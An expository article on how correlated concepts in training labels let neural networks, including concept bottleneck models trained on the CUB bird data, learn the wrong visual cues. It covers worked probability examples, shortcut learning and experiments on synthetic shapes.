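# Correlated concepts in training data and the limits of separating them by supervision

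## What does it mean to teach a network a concept with labels?

Concept supervision trains a neural network to report concepts, which are properties that a person can name and mark as present or absent in an input. A concept might be dark wings in a photograph of a bird, a bone spur in a knee X-ray, or a request for a reply in an email. Annotators label many inputs, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Users want the network to report dark wings because the wings are dark. But when two concepts usually occur together, a network can match nearly all the labels for one by responding to the other.

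Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 photographs of birds, recording for each one whether the wings are dark and whether the bird is on water.

| | On water | On land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wings | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Light wings | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each answer is a concept label for the whole photograph. The annotator looked at the wing to answer the first question and at the surroundings to answer the second, but the data set contains only the answers. The pixels of the wing are the cue for "dark wings", and those of the lake or field are the cue for "water habitat".

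The usual measure of how strongly two yes-or-no labels go together is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to zeros and ones. Write $n_{11}$ for the number of photographs with both concepts, $n_{00}$ for those with neither, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ for the mismatched examples, which have one concept without the other. Then

$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{\text{product of the two row totals and the two column totals}}}$$

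For the table above, this gives (450 × 450 − 50 × 50) / 250,000 = 0.8. A value of 0 means that habitat does not help predict wing colour, and 1 means that the two labels always agree. When each concept is present in half the photographs, the labels agree on a fraction (1 + φ)/2 of them, which here is 90%. So a network that ignored wings and reported "dark" whenever it detected water would be right on 900 of the 1,000 photographs.

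When one concept is much rarer than the other, φ can be low even if the rarer one never appears without the other. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, suppose 500 birds have dark wings, 100 photographs show water, and all the birds in those 100 are dark-winged. Then φ is only 0.33, the highest value possible with those totals. The table of counts is needed to see that the collection has no light-winged birds on water.

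### The concept predictor and its loss

The part of the network that outputs the value of a labelled concept is the concept predictor. For each concept it computes a raw score, called a logit, and squashes it into a number $\hat c$ between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the concept is present. Training compares that number with the label $c$, which is 1 or 0, by means of the binary cross-entropy:

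$$-\left[\,c \log \hat c + (1-c)\log(1-\hat c)\,\right]$$

For a bird with dark wings, only the first term counts. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, an output of 0.5 gives 0.69, and an output of 0.1, a confident mistake, gives 2.30. The concept loss adds up these values for every concept in every photograph, and training changes the network's parameters step by step to reduce the total.

Practitioners often weight the terms of the loss. In the bird data that most of this research uses, "absent" labels outnumber "present" ones by about nine to one, and an unweighted loss would favour a network that mostly predicts "absent". Weights can also reflect how sure the annotator was. With either adjustment, the loss still compares only the label and the output, so an output of 0.9 gives the same loss whether the network computed it from the wing or from the lake.

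### Concept bottleneck models

A network could predict concepts alongside its main task. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead revived an older idea from face and animal recognition, in which the network predicts the concepts first and then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. The method works on almost any network. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds the concept loss to that layer. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept values and $f$ turns those values into an answer, such as the species of a bird.

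Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the answer from the true labels. In use, $f$ receives the outputs of $g$, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on the outputs of $g$.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets the final task reshape the concept values. As λ shrinks to zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and as it grows the scheme approaches sequential training.

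The design is attractive because a person can read the concept values and change them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value and run $f$ again. Changing a value can also help explain a prediction, for example by showing that the predicted grade of arthritis would have been lower if the value for joint-space narrowing had been normal. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays by replacing predicted concept values with the annotated ones. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Independent training gave the lowest error once all ten had been replaced, as expected, because its $f$ had learned from true labels.

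Corrections by real users help less reliably. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants, one on fraudulent emails and one on two species of sparrow. In the email study, people classified 76% of emails correctly without help, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could edit those concepts. The differences among the three kinds of help were not statistically significant overall, but on emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts did better than people who saw only the answer (68% against 55%). Across both studies, concepts helped only when the task seemed hard, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively worked with the model.

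All of this assumes that a concept value tracks the concept it is named after. If the "dark wings" value actually tracks water, $f$ has learned to treat it as evidence about water. When a person inspects the wing and corrects the value, $f$ treats the correction as evidence about water too. Koh and colleagues saw something similar in a joint model for X-rays with λ set very low, where putting in the true concept values made the model's predictions slightly worse.

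### The Caltech-UCSD Birds data

Most experiments on bottleneck models use the same collection of photographs, known as CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes its 11,788 images of 200 bird species, gathered from Flickr. Crowdworkers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups (belly colour has 15 options) and the positions of 15 body parts. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. Habitat is not among them, so the water label in the example above is not in CUB, even though the photographs show the surroundings.

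Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy. Each label came from a single crowdworker, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. The researchers took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species. This left 112 attributes, which most later work on bottleneck models has also used. On these labels their models reached concept errors of 3.1% to 3.4%. Species errors were 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

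After the vote, all photographs of a species carry identical concept labels, even for parts that are out of view, so a network that recognises the species can get every concept right without looking for any of them in the image. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement must be crowdworkers' mistakes, but restricting the comparison to the labels that workers were surest of raised agreement only to 84%. Concept accuracies around 97% are therefore hard to explain unless the networks use cues to the species to predict its typical features.

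Koh and colleagues also pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. Species error rose to 63% for an ordinary network and to between 48% and 50% for bottleneck models. They attribute the bottleneck models' advantage to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, for example, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training. Bottleneck models lack this protection when dark wings themselves are correlated with water, as in the table of 1,000 photographs.

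### Probes

Researchers can also look for concepts in a network that was not trained to report them. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, trained to predict a labelled property from a network's internal activations while the network stays frozen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work on word representations around 2015, and researchers proposed it for vision soon after. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got 9% of concept labels wrong, about three times the error of the bottleneck models.

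A successful probe shows that the property can be predicted from the network's activations, but not that the network uses this information in its own predictions. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method. Probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, so a probe's score should be compared with a baseline. Because a probe is itself a concept predictor, trained with the same kind of labels and usually the same loss, a "dark wings" probe fitted to the 1,000 photographs could also reach 90% by detecting water.

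### Accuracy, the right cue and purity

Discussions of concept learning often conflate the correctness of an output, its reliance on the right cue, and the purity of the representation behind it. Three imaginary predictors of "dark wings" show that a predictor can have some of these properties without the others. The entries are the scores each predictor would give, and any score above 0.5 counts as "dark".

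| Photograph | Responds to water only | Responds to wing, slightly to water | Responds to wing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark wings, water (450) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dark wings, land (50) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Light wings, water (50) | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Light wings, land (450) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct out of 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The water-only predictor is usually correct, but it never uses the wing. If all four combinations were equally common, it would be right only half the time. The predictor that responds slightly to water makes every yes-or-no decision according to the wing, so by that standard it relies on the right cue. But its score is impure, because 0.95 and 0.80 both mean "dark" and a later stage of the network could use the difference to determine whether the bird is on water. Only the wing-only predictor has a pure representation, one that changes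 with its own concept's cue and not with the other concept's. A network that relies on the right cue can still give the wrong answer, for example when the wing is in deep shade.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish between encoding all the information about a concept and encoding only that information. The concept loss pushes a component toward the first but does not require the second, so a component with enough capacity could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. This extra information is called leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some of it is useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. However, a correlation between two concept outputs does not prove that either is impure. The wing-only predictor's decisions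 correlate with habitat at 0.8 on these photographs because the wings themselves do.

Real networks can predict concepts accurately without relying on the right cue. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) tested six bottleneck models on CUB, five of which had concept accuracies of 95% or 96%. For those five, heat maps that estimate how much each image region contributed to an output placed only 28% to 40% of the contribution inside the region where the concept was. Another way of drawing the maps gave 65% to 68%, so the figure depends heavily on the tool. Saralajew and colleagues avoided heat maps by building a network in which each concept score comes from one small patch of the image. With species-level labels, the scores for head concepts peaked near the correct part in 80% of cases and those for body concepts in 18%, mostly because the network judged the body from the head. Training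 the same network on per-image labels changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, which suggests that the labels were a large part of the cause.

Koh and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that a model can learn spurious correlations and still show high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. Computer vision researchers had studied the problem before bottleneck models took their present form. *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* (Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman, 2014) gives the example of a classifier that must learn "furry" from pictures in which the furry animals are also brown. The classifier is liable to learn "brown", or some blend of the two, because either separates the examples. In an example from CUB, the paper shows a standard "brown wing" classifier that relied mainly on the bird's head. It proposes a training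 method in which unrelated attributes compete for image features.

They also asked whether the confusion matters, given that object recognition has long benefited from background context. They thought it did for attributes. With $k$ yes-or-no attributes there are up to $2^k$ combinations, training data cover a fraction of them, and new kinds of object may well combine attributes in new ways. People who use an attribute's name also expect the results to match it. A shopper who searches for pointy-toed shoes does not want black ones instead.

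## Why can labels fail to say which features belong to which concept?

### When two concepts always occur together

Take the collection of 1,000 photographs again, but suppose that it contains no mismatched birds.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Dark wings | 500 | 0 |
| Light wings | 0 | 500 |

Write $\hat c(\text{wing}, \text{habitat})$ for the output of the "dark wings" predictor on each kind of bird. Its average loss is

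$$-\tfrac12 \log \hat c(\text{dark}, \text{water}) \;-\; \tfrac12 \log\left[1-\hat c(\text{light}, \text{land})\right]$$

The training loss does not depend on a predictor's outputs for dark-winged birds on land or light-winged birds on water, because the training data contains neither. A predictor that uses only wing color, one that uses only habitat and one that averages the two can all output 0.95 for dark-winged birds on water and 0.05 for light-winged birds on land. All three have a loss of 0.05, but for a dark-winged bird on land they would output 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5, respectively.

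More photographs from the same source would only add to the filled cells, so the three predictors would still tie after a million photographs. They also tie on held-out photographs from that source, so picking the model with the best validation score does not help. The habitat label does not help either, because it is identical to the wing label on every photograph. A network that swapped its two outputs would have exactly the same total loss.

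Jayaraman and colleagues point out that concepts not on the list can also fit the labels. In their example of furry brown animals, "has ears" and "land-dwelling" fit too, and a classifier can predict "furry" using any direction in feature space that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) make the argument using sets of solutions in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They built images in which colour and shape each take several values, and trained networks only on "diagonal" images, where colour 1 always comes with shape 1, colour 2 with shape 2, and so on. Every parameter setting that sorts all images by colour has zero loss on the diagonal, and so does every setting that sorts them all by shape. The two sets don't overlap, because a network can't output both "1" and "2" for an image with colour 1 and shape 2. Zero training loss therefore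 can't establish which set the network is in, if either.

This situation is called underspecification, a term D'Amour and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes a training pipeline as underspecified when it can produce many distinct predictors that perform equally well on validation data from the same source but behave differently in use. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test needed to tell two such predictors apart. One photograph of a dark-winged bird on land is enough to distinguish the wing reader from the habitat reader.

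But filling one empty cell removes only part of the ambiguity. Suppose photographers add dark-winged birds on land but find no light-winged birds on water. A predictor that uses only habitat now makes mistakes, but one that predicts "dark" whenever it detects a dark wing or water still fits every label. The earlier collection with φ = 0.33 had this gap.

### When the cue is hard to read

The tie also holds only if the network detects both cues perfectly. In real photographs, a wing may be small, folded or in shade while the lake fills half the picture. The loss is then lower when the network relies on the clearer cue, even if that cue belongs to the other concept.

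With the original proportions, 0.45 of the photographs show dark wings on water, 0.45 show light wings on land, and each mismatched combination makes up 0.05. In this example, the network always reads the habitat correctly and reads the wing correctly 80% of the time, whatever the habitat. Dark wings on land that it reads correctly make up 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of all photographs, and light wings on land that it misreads as dark make up 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. When the network reads a wing on land as dark, the probability that the wing is dark is therefore 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31, so "light" is the better answer.

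| What the network reads | Share of photographs | Probability of dark wings |
|---|---|---|
| Wing looks dark, water | 37% | 0.97 |
| Wing looks light, water | 13% | 0.69 |
| Wing looks dark, land | 13% | 0.31 |
| Wing looks light, land | 37% | 0.03 |

These four probabilities are the best outputs any network could give from these readings. The wing's appearance changes the score but never moves it across 0.5, so every yes-or-no answer follows the habitat. Those answers are correct for 90% of photographs from this source and 50% of a balanced test set. A predictor that used only the wing would be correct for 80% of both, but its average loss would be 0.50, compared with 0.33 for habitat alone and 0.25 for the best use of both. Unlimited data would not change this ranking, because it would only let the network estimate the four probabilities more exactly.

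The condition under which the wing wins follows from Bayes' rule. Let $a$ be the fraction of photographs on which the two labels agree, and $r$ the fraction of wings that the network reads correctly. For a bird on land whose wing looks dark, the odds that the wing really is dark are

$$\frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here the first factor is 1/9 and the second is 4, which gives odds of 4 to 9. The wing decides the answer when the product exceeds 1, and that happens exactly when

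$$r > a = \frac{1+\varphi}{2}$$

So the wing determines the network's answer only if the network reads the wing correctly more often than the habitat label predicts the wing label. Call this threshold $a$. At a correlation of 0.8, $a$ is 90%. A wing that the network reads correctly 80% of the time determines the answer only if the correlation is below 0.6. If the network reads the habitat correctly only a fraction $h$ of the time, and its mistakes about the two cues are independent, the threshold falls from $a$ to $ah + (1-a)(1-h)$. At a correlation of 0.8 with $h$ = 0.85, the threshold is 78%, so a wing read correctly 80% of the time determines the answer.

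*Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a similar condition for a model in which the label is a noisy function of a core feature and a spurious feature is a noisy function of the label. Roughly, ordinary training is sure to learn usable core features only when there is less noise between the core feature and the label than between the label and the spurious feature.

Photographs also differ in clarity, so the more reliable cue can vary from one photograph to the next. If a network identifies clear wings correctly 99% of the time and blurred wings 70% of the time, and can tell the two apart, then at a correlation of 0.8 it does best by using the wing in clear photographs and the habitat in blurred ones. A test set of clear photographs would not reveal its reliance on habitat in blurred ones.

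The species-level labels on CUB have a comparable effect even when the wing is clearly visible. A bird's species always determines the voted label, but the body part in a given photograph sometimes does not match that label. The best predictor of these labels therefore probably identifies the species and gives less weight to the part.

### When the right cue is clear and training still uses another

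In these cases, relying on the habitat lowers the network's loss. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them from cases in which the true cue fully determines the label. If the network can always read the wing and the data contain mismatched birds, the best predictor uses the wing alone. Even then, training on a finite sample can produce a network that relies more on the habitat than on the wing.

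Puli and colleagues reproduced this with a linear classifier, which is simple enough to analyse. Each input had 300 numbers. One always equalled the label (+1 or −1), another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the rest were random noise. The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right. It scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut and the label agreed and about 30% of those where the two disagreed.

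The classifier relies on the shortcut because the loss rewards confident correct answers. Its margin on an example is its score multiplied by the true label, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, and gradient descent on separable data tends towards the classifier that reaches a given minimum margin with the smallest weights. Because the shortcut is ten times larger, a small weight on it produces a large margin on the 90% of examples where it is right. The classifier in effect memorises the remaining 100 or so examples by using their individual noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, with enough noise dimensions and a large enough shortcut, such a classifier has smaller weights than any that relies more on the true cue. They also prove that, when there are fewer dimensions than examples, a linear classifier with the same margin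 on every example must use only the true cue. The labels therefore contained enough information in this case, and the loss and the optimiser caused the failure.

Learning one cue also weakens the training signal for another. *Complexity Matters* (2024) analyses a network with one part for the core feature and another for a spurious feature that agrees with the label on a fraction λ of examples. Once the spurious part has learned to output probabilities of λ and 1 − λ, the remaining error is 1 − λ on each matched example and λ on each mismatched one. The average error is then 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ before training, so the network learns the core feature at 4λ(1 − λ) times the original rate. That factor is 0.36 at 90% agreement and 0.04 at 99%. At 100% it is zero, so the labels provide no further signal for learning the core feature.

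### Which cue a network learns first

The order in which a network learns features matters. Researchers had already proposed that neural networks generalise well because training tends to find simple functions (simplicity bias). In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that this bias can also make networks miss useful features. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with it. One of their data sets had 50 features, each of which could predict the label perfectly. One feature needed only a single threshold, while the others needed several.

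Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling the values of some features among the examples. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network ranked positives above negatives no better than chance. Shuffling all 49 other features had no effect. Standard image networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck also used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. When the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and the complex ones predicted it perfectly, networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data.

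Scimeca and colleagues looked for such an order among visual cues by testing their networks on off-diagonal images. On drawings of simple shapes, a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer (an image network built on the same design as language models) sorted almost entirely by colour and did no better than chance on the other cues. A convolutional network also favoured colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and then on age. When the researchers left colour out of the training design for the drawings, networks relied on scale. They attribute the order to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes a cue. Far more of the possible parameter settings correspond to simple cues, so training is more likely to arrive at one of those settings.

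Simplicity is hard to define outside constructed data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less predictive but more strongly amplified in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied mainly on the shortcut. Because the features were correlated, even an optimal classifier would have used the shortcut to some degree, so Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that level as bias. This bias was greater in deeper networks.

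Their theory gives a compact rule for a wide two-layer network with the common ReLU activation. If $a_i$ is the amplification of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ is a quantity that rises with its predictivity, then the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

Enough amplification can therefore make up for lower predictivity. In a purely linear network the difference disappears, which seems to conflict with the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because the inputs in Hermann and colleagues' experiments had no noise dimensions that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions.

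For photographs, the number of pixels a cue occupies is a plausible measure of its availability. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and an image network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They also tested networks on Waterbirds, a collection that places land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The background has a similar size advantage there, since a lake occupies more pixels than a small dark wing. Networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and removing patches of the background, or its colour, improved accuracy on the mismatched birds.

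Shah and colleagues call the bias toward simple features "extreme", a description that fits constructed data better than ordinary photographs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) cites a study of networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Those networks tended to learn simpler features earlier and rely on them more, but complex features still played a role. The bias also depends on the network's design. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, cites 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues, who describe a built-in Occam's razor in deep networks, and by Teney and colleagues, who reversed the bias by changing the networks' activation functions.

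### How the amount of data and the architecture matter

When the data contain mismatched birds and the wing is clear, more photographs can change which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when the change happens. They treat learning as compression: the total cost of a solution is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor plus the number needed to correct its mistakes on the labels. The description is a fixed cost, while the corrections grow with the number of examples $N$. A cheap predictor therefore wins on small data sets, and a more accurate one takes over when

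$$N > \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the better predictor}}{\text{bits it saves per example}}$$

Suppose a habitat predictor takes 200 bits to describe and a wing predictor takes 2,000. If the two agree on 90% of photographs, the habitat predictor needs 0.47 extra bits per photograph, so the wing predictor gives a shorter total description after about 3,800 photographs. If they agree on 99%, the habitat predictor needs 0.08 extra bits per photograph, and the wing predictor gives a shorter total only after about 22,000. If they agree on every photograph, the habitat predictor needs no extra bits and always gives the shorter description.

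Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Networks had to decide whether a digit was below or above 5, and a misleading colour offered a simple shortcut. As the training set grew, networks moved from using the colour to using the digit's shape. In a second design, the images carried small watermarks that showed which environment an image came from, which helped predict its label. The watermarks were more predictive than the shape but came in many patterns that a network had to learn one by one. Networks relied on the shape with moderate amounts of data, then shifted with more data to the watermarks, which would be useless in a new environment. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all the designs, although real networks switched gradually rather than suddenly as the theory predicts.

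More data can therefore stop a network from relying on an easy shortcut and later lead it to learn a difficult one. In the shaded-wing example, the most predictive solution also uses the habitat, so a larger data set moves the network towards using it. Concept supervision may also make the habitat unusually easy to use. A network that has to report both concepts must learn to detect water for the habitat output anyway, so using the same features for "dark wings" takes little extra learning.

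Different network designs also respond differently to the same data. Paren compared a Transformer, the design behind current language models, with a plain multilayer network on synthetic features called parities. To use a parity, a network must work out which bits in a string matter and whether an odd or even number of them are 1. Longer strings make the feature harder to extract but no less predictive. The Transformer coped better with noisy features and the plain network with long ones. In one test, the data contained one feature that was always right and five short ones that were right 60% of the time. Both networks fitted the 8,000 training examples almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable feature once it had ten or more bits (14 if the weak features had only two).

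Extra data sometimes made the Transformer worse. With a fixed number of training steps, its test accuracy on an 18-bit parity was 76% after training on 8,000 examples and 50% after 80,000. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, accuracy with the larger set was 100%. A network may therefore fail to use additional examples simply because training stops too soon. The Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain network and different training settings, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of architecture.

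### Predicting one concept from many others

So far the argument has followed a single pair of concepts, but bottleneck models on CUB usually have 112, and a network can combine several of them to predict another. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on the error of such a predictor. They suppose that a model already knows some concepts perfectly and needs to predict another one, called $j$. The known concepts supply rules of the form "when concept $i$ has the value $r$, concept $j$ has the value $q$". According to their Theorem 6.1, some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

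$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

Here $s$ is the number of rules. Each rule must apply to at least a fraction $\beta$ of all examples and be wrong on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples it applies to. The predictor uses the first rule in the list that applies. If none applies, it predicts that concept $j$ is absent. The term $(1-\beta)^s$ is meant to cover those cases.

If each rule applies to at least 30% of examples and is wrong in at most 5% of those cases, the bound on the error rate is 0.05 + 0.7³, or about 0.39, with three rules and 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, with ten. With ten rules, a network could therefore predict the concept with at least 92% accuracy without using the concept's cue.

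The proof relies on independence, which the theorem does not list among its assumptions. Raman and colleagues multiply separate probabilities to find the probability that no earlier rule applied, which is valid only if the rules' conditions are independent. They also use each rule's overall error rate, although the predictor checks a rule only on examples to which no earlier rule applied.

The bound can fail when known concepts occur together. Suppose that ten known concepts are all present in half of the examples and all absent in the other half. Concept $j$ is present whenever they are, and is present at random half the time when they are absent. Then $\alpha$ = 0, $\beta$ = 0.5 and $s$ = 10, so the bound is about 0.001. But the ten rules contain no more information than one. In the half of the examples where the known concepts are absent, no predictor based on them can do better than chance,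 so the true error is 0.25. Attributes that occur together because they belong to the same species could cause the same problem in bird data.

The result can fail even when the known concepts are independent. Suppose five independent concepts are each present half the time, and concept $j$ is always present when at least two of them are and present half the time otherwise. Each rule "if this one is present, so is $j$" is wrong in 1/32 of the cases where it applies, so the bound is 1/32 + 1/32, or 0.063. But six of the 32 equally likely combinations have at most one of the five present, so even the best predictor has an error of 3/32, or 0.094, which exceeds the bound.

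The proof works if each new rule meets both requirements among the examples that earlier rules left undecided. Without that assumption, a safe bound on the error is $s\alpha$ plus the fraction of examples to which no rule applies. Dependence can also make prediction easier than the theorem implies. In the table of 1,000 photographs, the rules "water means dark wings" and "land means light wings" are each wrong 10% of the time, and one of them always applies. The theorem's formula gives 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, but the actual error is 0.10.

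Even a corrected bound would show only that there is an accurate predictor that does not use the concept's own cue. Whether training finds that predictor depends on how easily the network can extract the other concepts, and training on their labels already rewards it for extracting them.

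## What happens when the correlation between two labelled concepts is raised step by step?

If the arguments so far are right, a network should rely more on one concept's cue to predict another as their labels become more strongly correlated. This is hard to test on photographs, because nobody can change how often dark-winged birds appear on water without changing much else in the collection. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, used computer-generated scenes instead, so they could set the correlation between two concepts directly.

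Each image showed two to four solids of random size, material and colour. The concepts were six shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). For each data set, the researchers generated 10,000 images and labelled each with the shapes it contained but not their positions. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to report all six shapes, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They left out the second stage of the bottleneck model because they wanted to know only whether the network had learned the concepts. They tested the network on separate images in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

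### One pair, from a correlation of 0 to 1

In the first experiment, only the torus and the icosphere were correlated. Accuracy on the torus stayed the same at every correlation from 0 to 1, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9. When Heidemann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the training images, the drop began at progressively lower correlations.

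The number of mismatched images helps explain this. If each shape is present in half the images, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 5% of them mismatched, or 500 out of 10,000. About 250 of those show an icosphere without a torus. A fifth of the data contains only about 50 such images. Heidemann and colleagues think the falling number of mismatched images is one reason for the earlier drop. The other is that the icosphere seems harder to learn and may need more examples than the torus, judging by the two accuracies when the correlation was close to zero. This agrees with the earlier result that a predictor uses the other concept's cue when it can't detect its own reliably enough.

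So 0.9 is not a general safety limit. It depends on the shapes and the amount of data, and presumably on the network too.

### All 15 pairs at a correlation of 1

Heidemann and colleagues then made a data set for each possible pair of shapes, in which the two always appeared together or not at all. The table gives accuracy on the uncorrelated test images, averaged over three seeds. The sums are added here.

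| Pair in training | First shape | Second shape | Sum | Other shapes below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 144.5% | none |
| Cube, cylinder | 70.5% | 74.4% | 144.9% | none |
| Cube, cone | 45.1% | 99.8% | 144.9% | cylinder 80.7% |
| Cube, torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | 144.0% | cylinder 77.2% |
| Cube, icosphere | 66.2% | 76.9% | 143.1% | none |
| Sphere, cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% | 142.6% | none |
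| Sphere, cone | 52.0% | 91.1% | 143.1% | none |
| Sphere, torus | 43.3% | 99.3% | 142.6% | icosphere 84.8% |
| Sphere, icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5% | none |
| Cylinder, cone | 44.5% | 98.5% | 143.0% | cube 74.2% |
| Cylinder, torus | 46.9% | 99.3% | 146.2% | cube 74.6% |
| Cylinder, icosphere | 70.3% | 73.6% | 143.9% | none |
| Cone, torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | 144.7% | none |
| Cone, icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9% | none |
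| Torus, icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% | sphere 82.3% |

Heidemann and colleagues conclude that the network learns either one of the two concepts or both "only to an extent". A simpler description may be that the network gives the same answer for both shapes, which would explain why the sums are nearly the same in every row.

Suppose that the network's two outputs always agree, as the identical labels allow, and that they are correct whenever a test image contains both shapes or neither. On an image with only one of the shapes, the shared answer must be right for one concept and wrong for the other. If $m$ is the fraction of test images that contain both or neither, the two accuracies add up to

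$$2m + (1-m) = 1 + m$$

If the test images contain two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, then $m$ is 44.4%, slightly below half because a scene with few objects has less room for a second shape. The predicted sum is therefore 144.4%, and the observed sums range from 142.6% to 146.2%. A network that output "icosphere" whenever it detected a torus would label the icosphere correctly in 44.4% of the images, close to the 43.1% in the last row. A network that output both shapes whenever it detected either would score 72.2% on each, almost exactly the result for sphere and icosphere.

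On this reading, any gain in one concept's accuracy lowers the other's. The concept that is easier to recognise seems to do better. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the cone and the torus do well because they have very distinctive features. The torus stayed above 99% in four of its five pairs, but fell to 77.5% when paired with the cone. So a distinctive shape keeps its high accuracy only when its partner is less distinctive.

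### Damage to shapes outside the pair

The network also made mistakes about shapes whose labels were not correlated with anything. When the cube and the cone always appeared together, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 80.7%, although the cylinder's labels were as informative as before. In each of the six such cases in the table, one of the paired shapes scored below 50%, and the shape outside the pair that lost accuracy was the one that looks most like that low-scoring shape (the cylinder for the cube, or the sphere for the icosphere).

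Heidemann and colleagues suspected that similar shapes normally share features inside the network, so if the correlation stops the network from learning features for the cube, the cylinder output can't use them either. When they tested this by training a separate network for each concept, accuracy on the affected shapes rose by 15 to 21 points. Accuracy on the cylinder, for example, rose from 80.7% to 99.0%.

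This shows that sharing a network causes most of the damage, but the missing cube features can't fully explain why. A network trained only on cylinder labels never receives a cube label, yet it still learns to tell cylinders from cubes. Something about learning all six concepts together kept the shared network from learning this distinction, even though the cylinder labels alone are enough to learn it.

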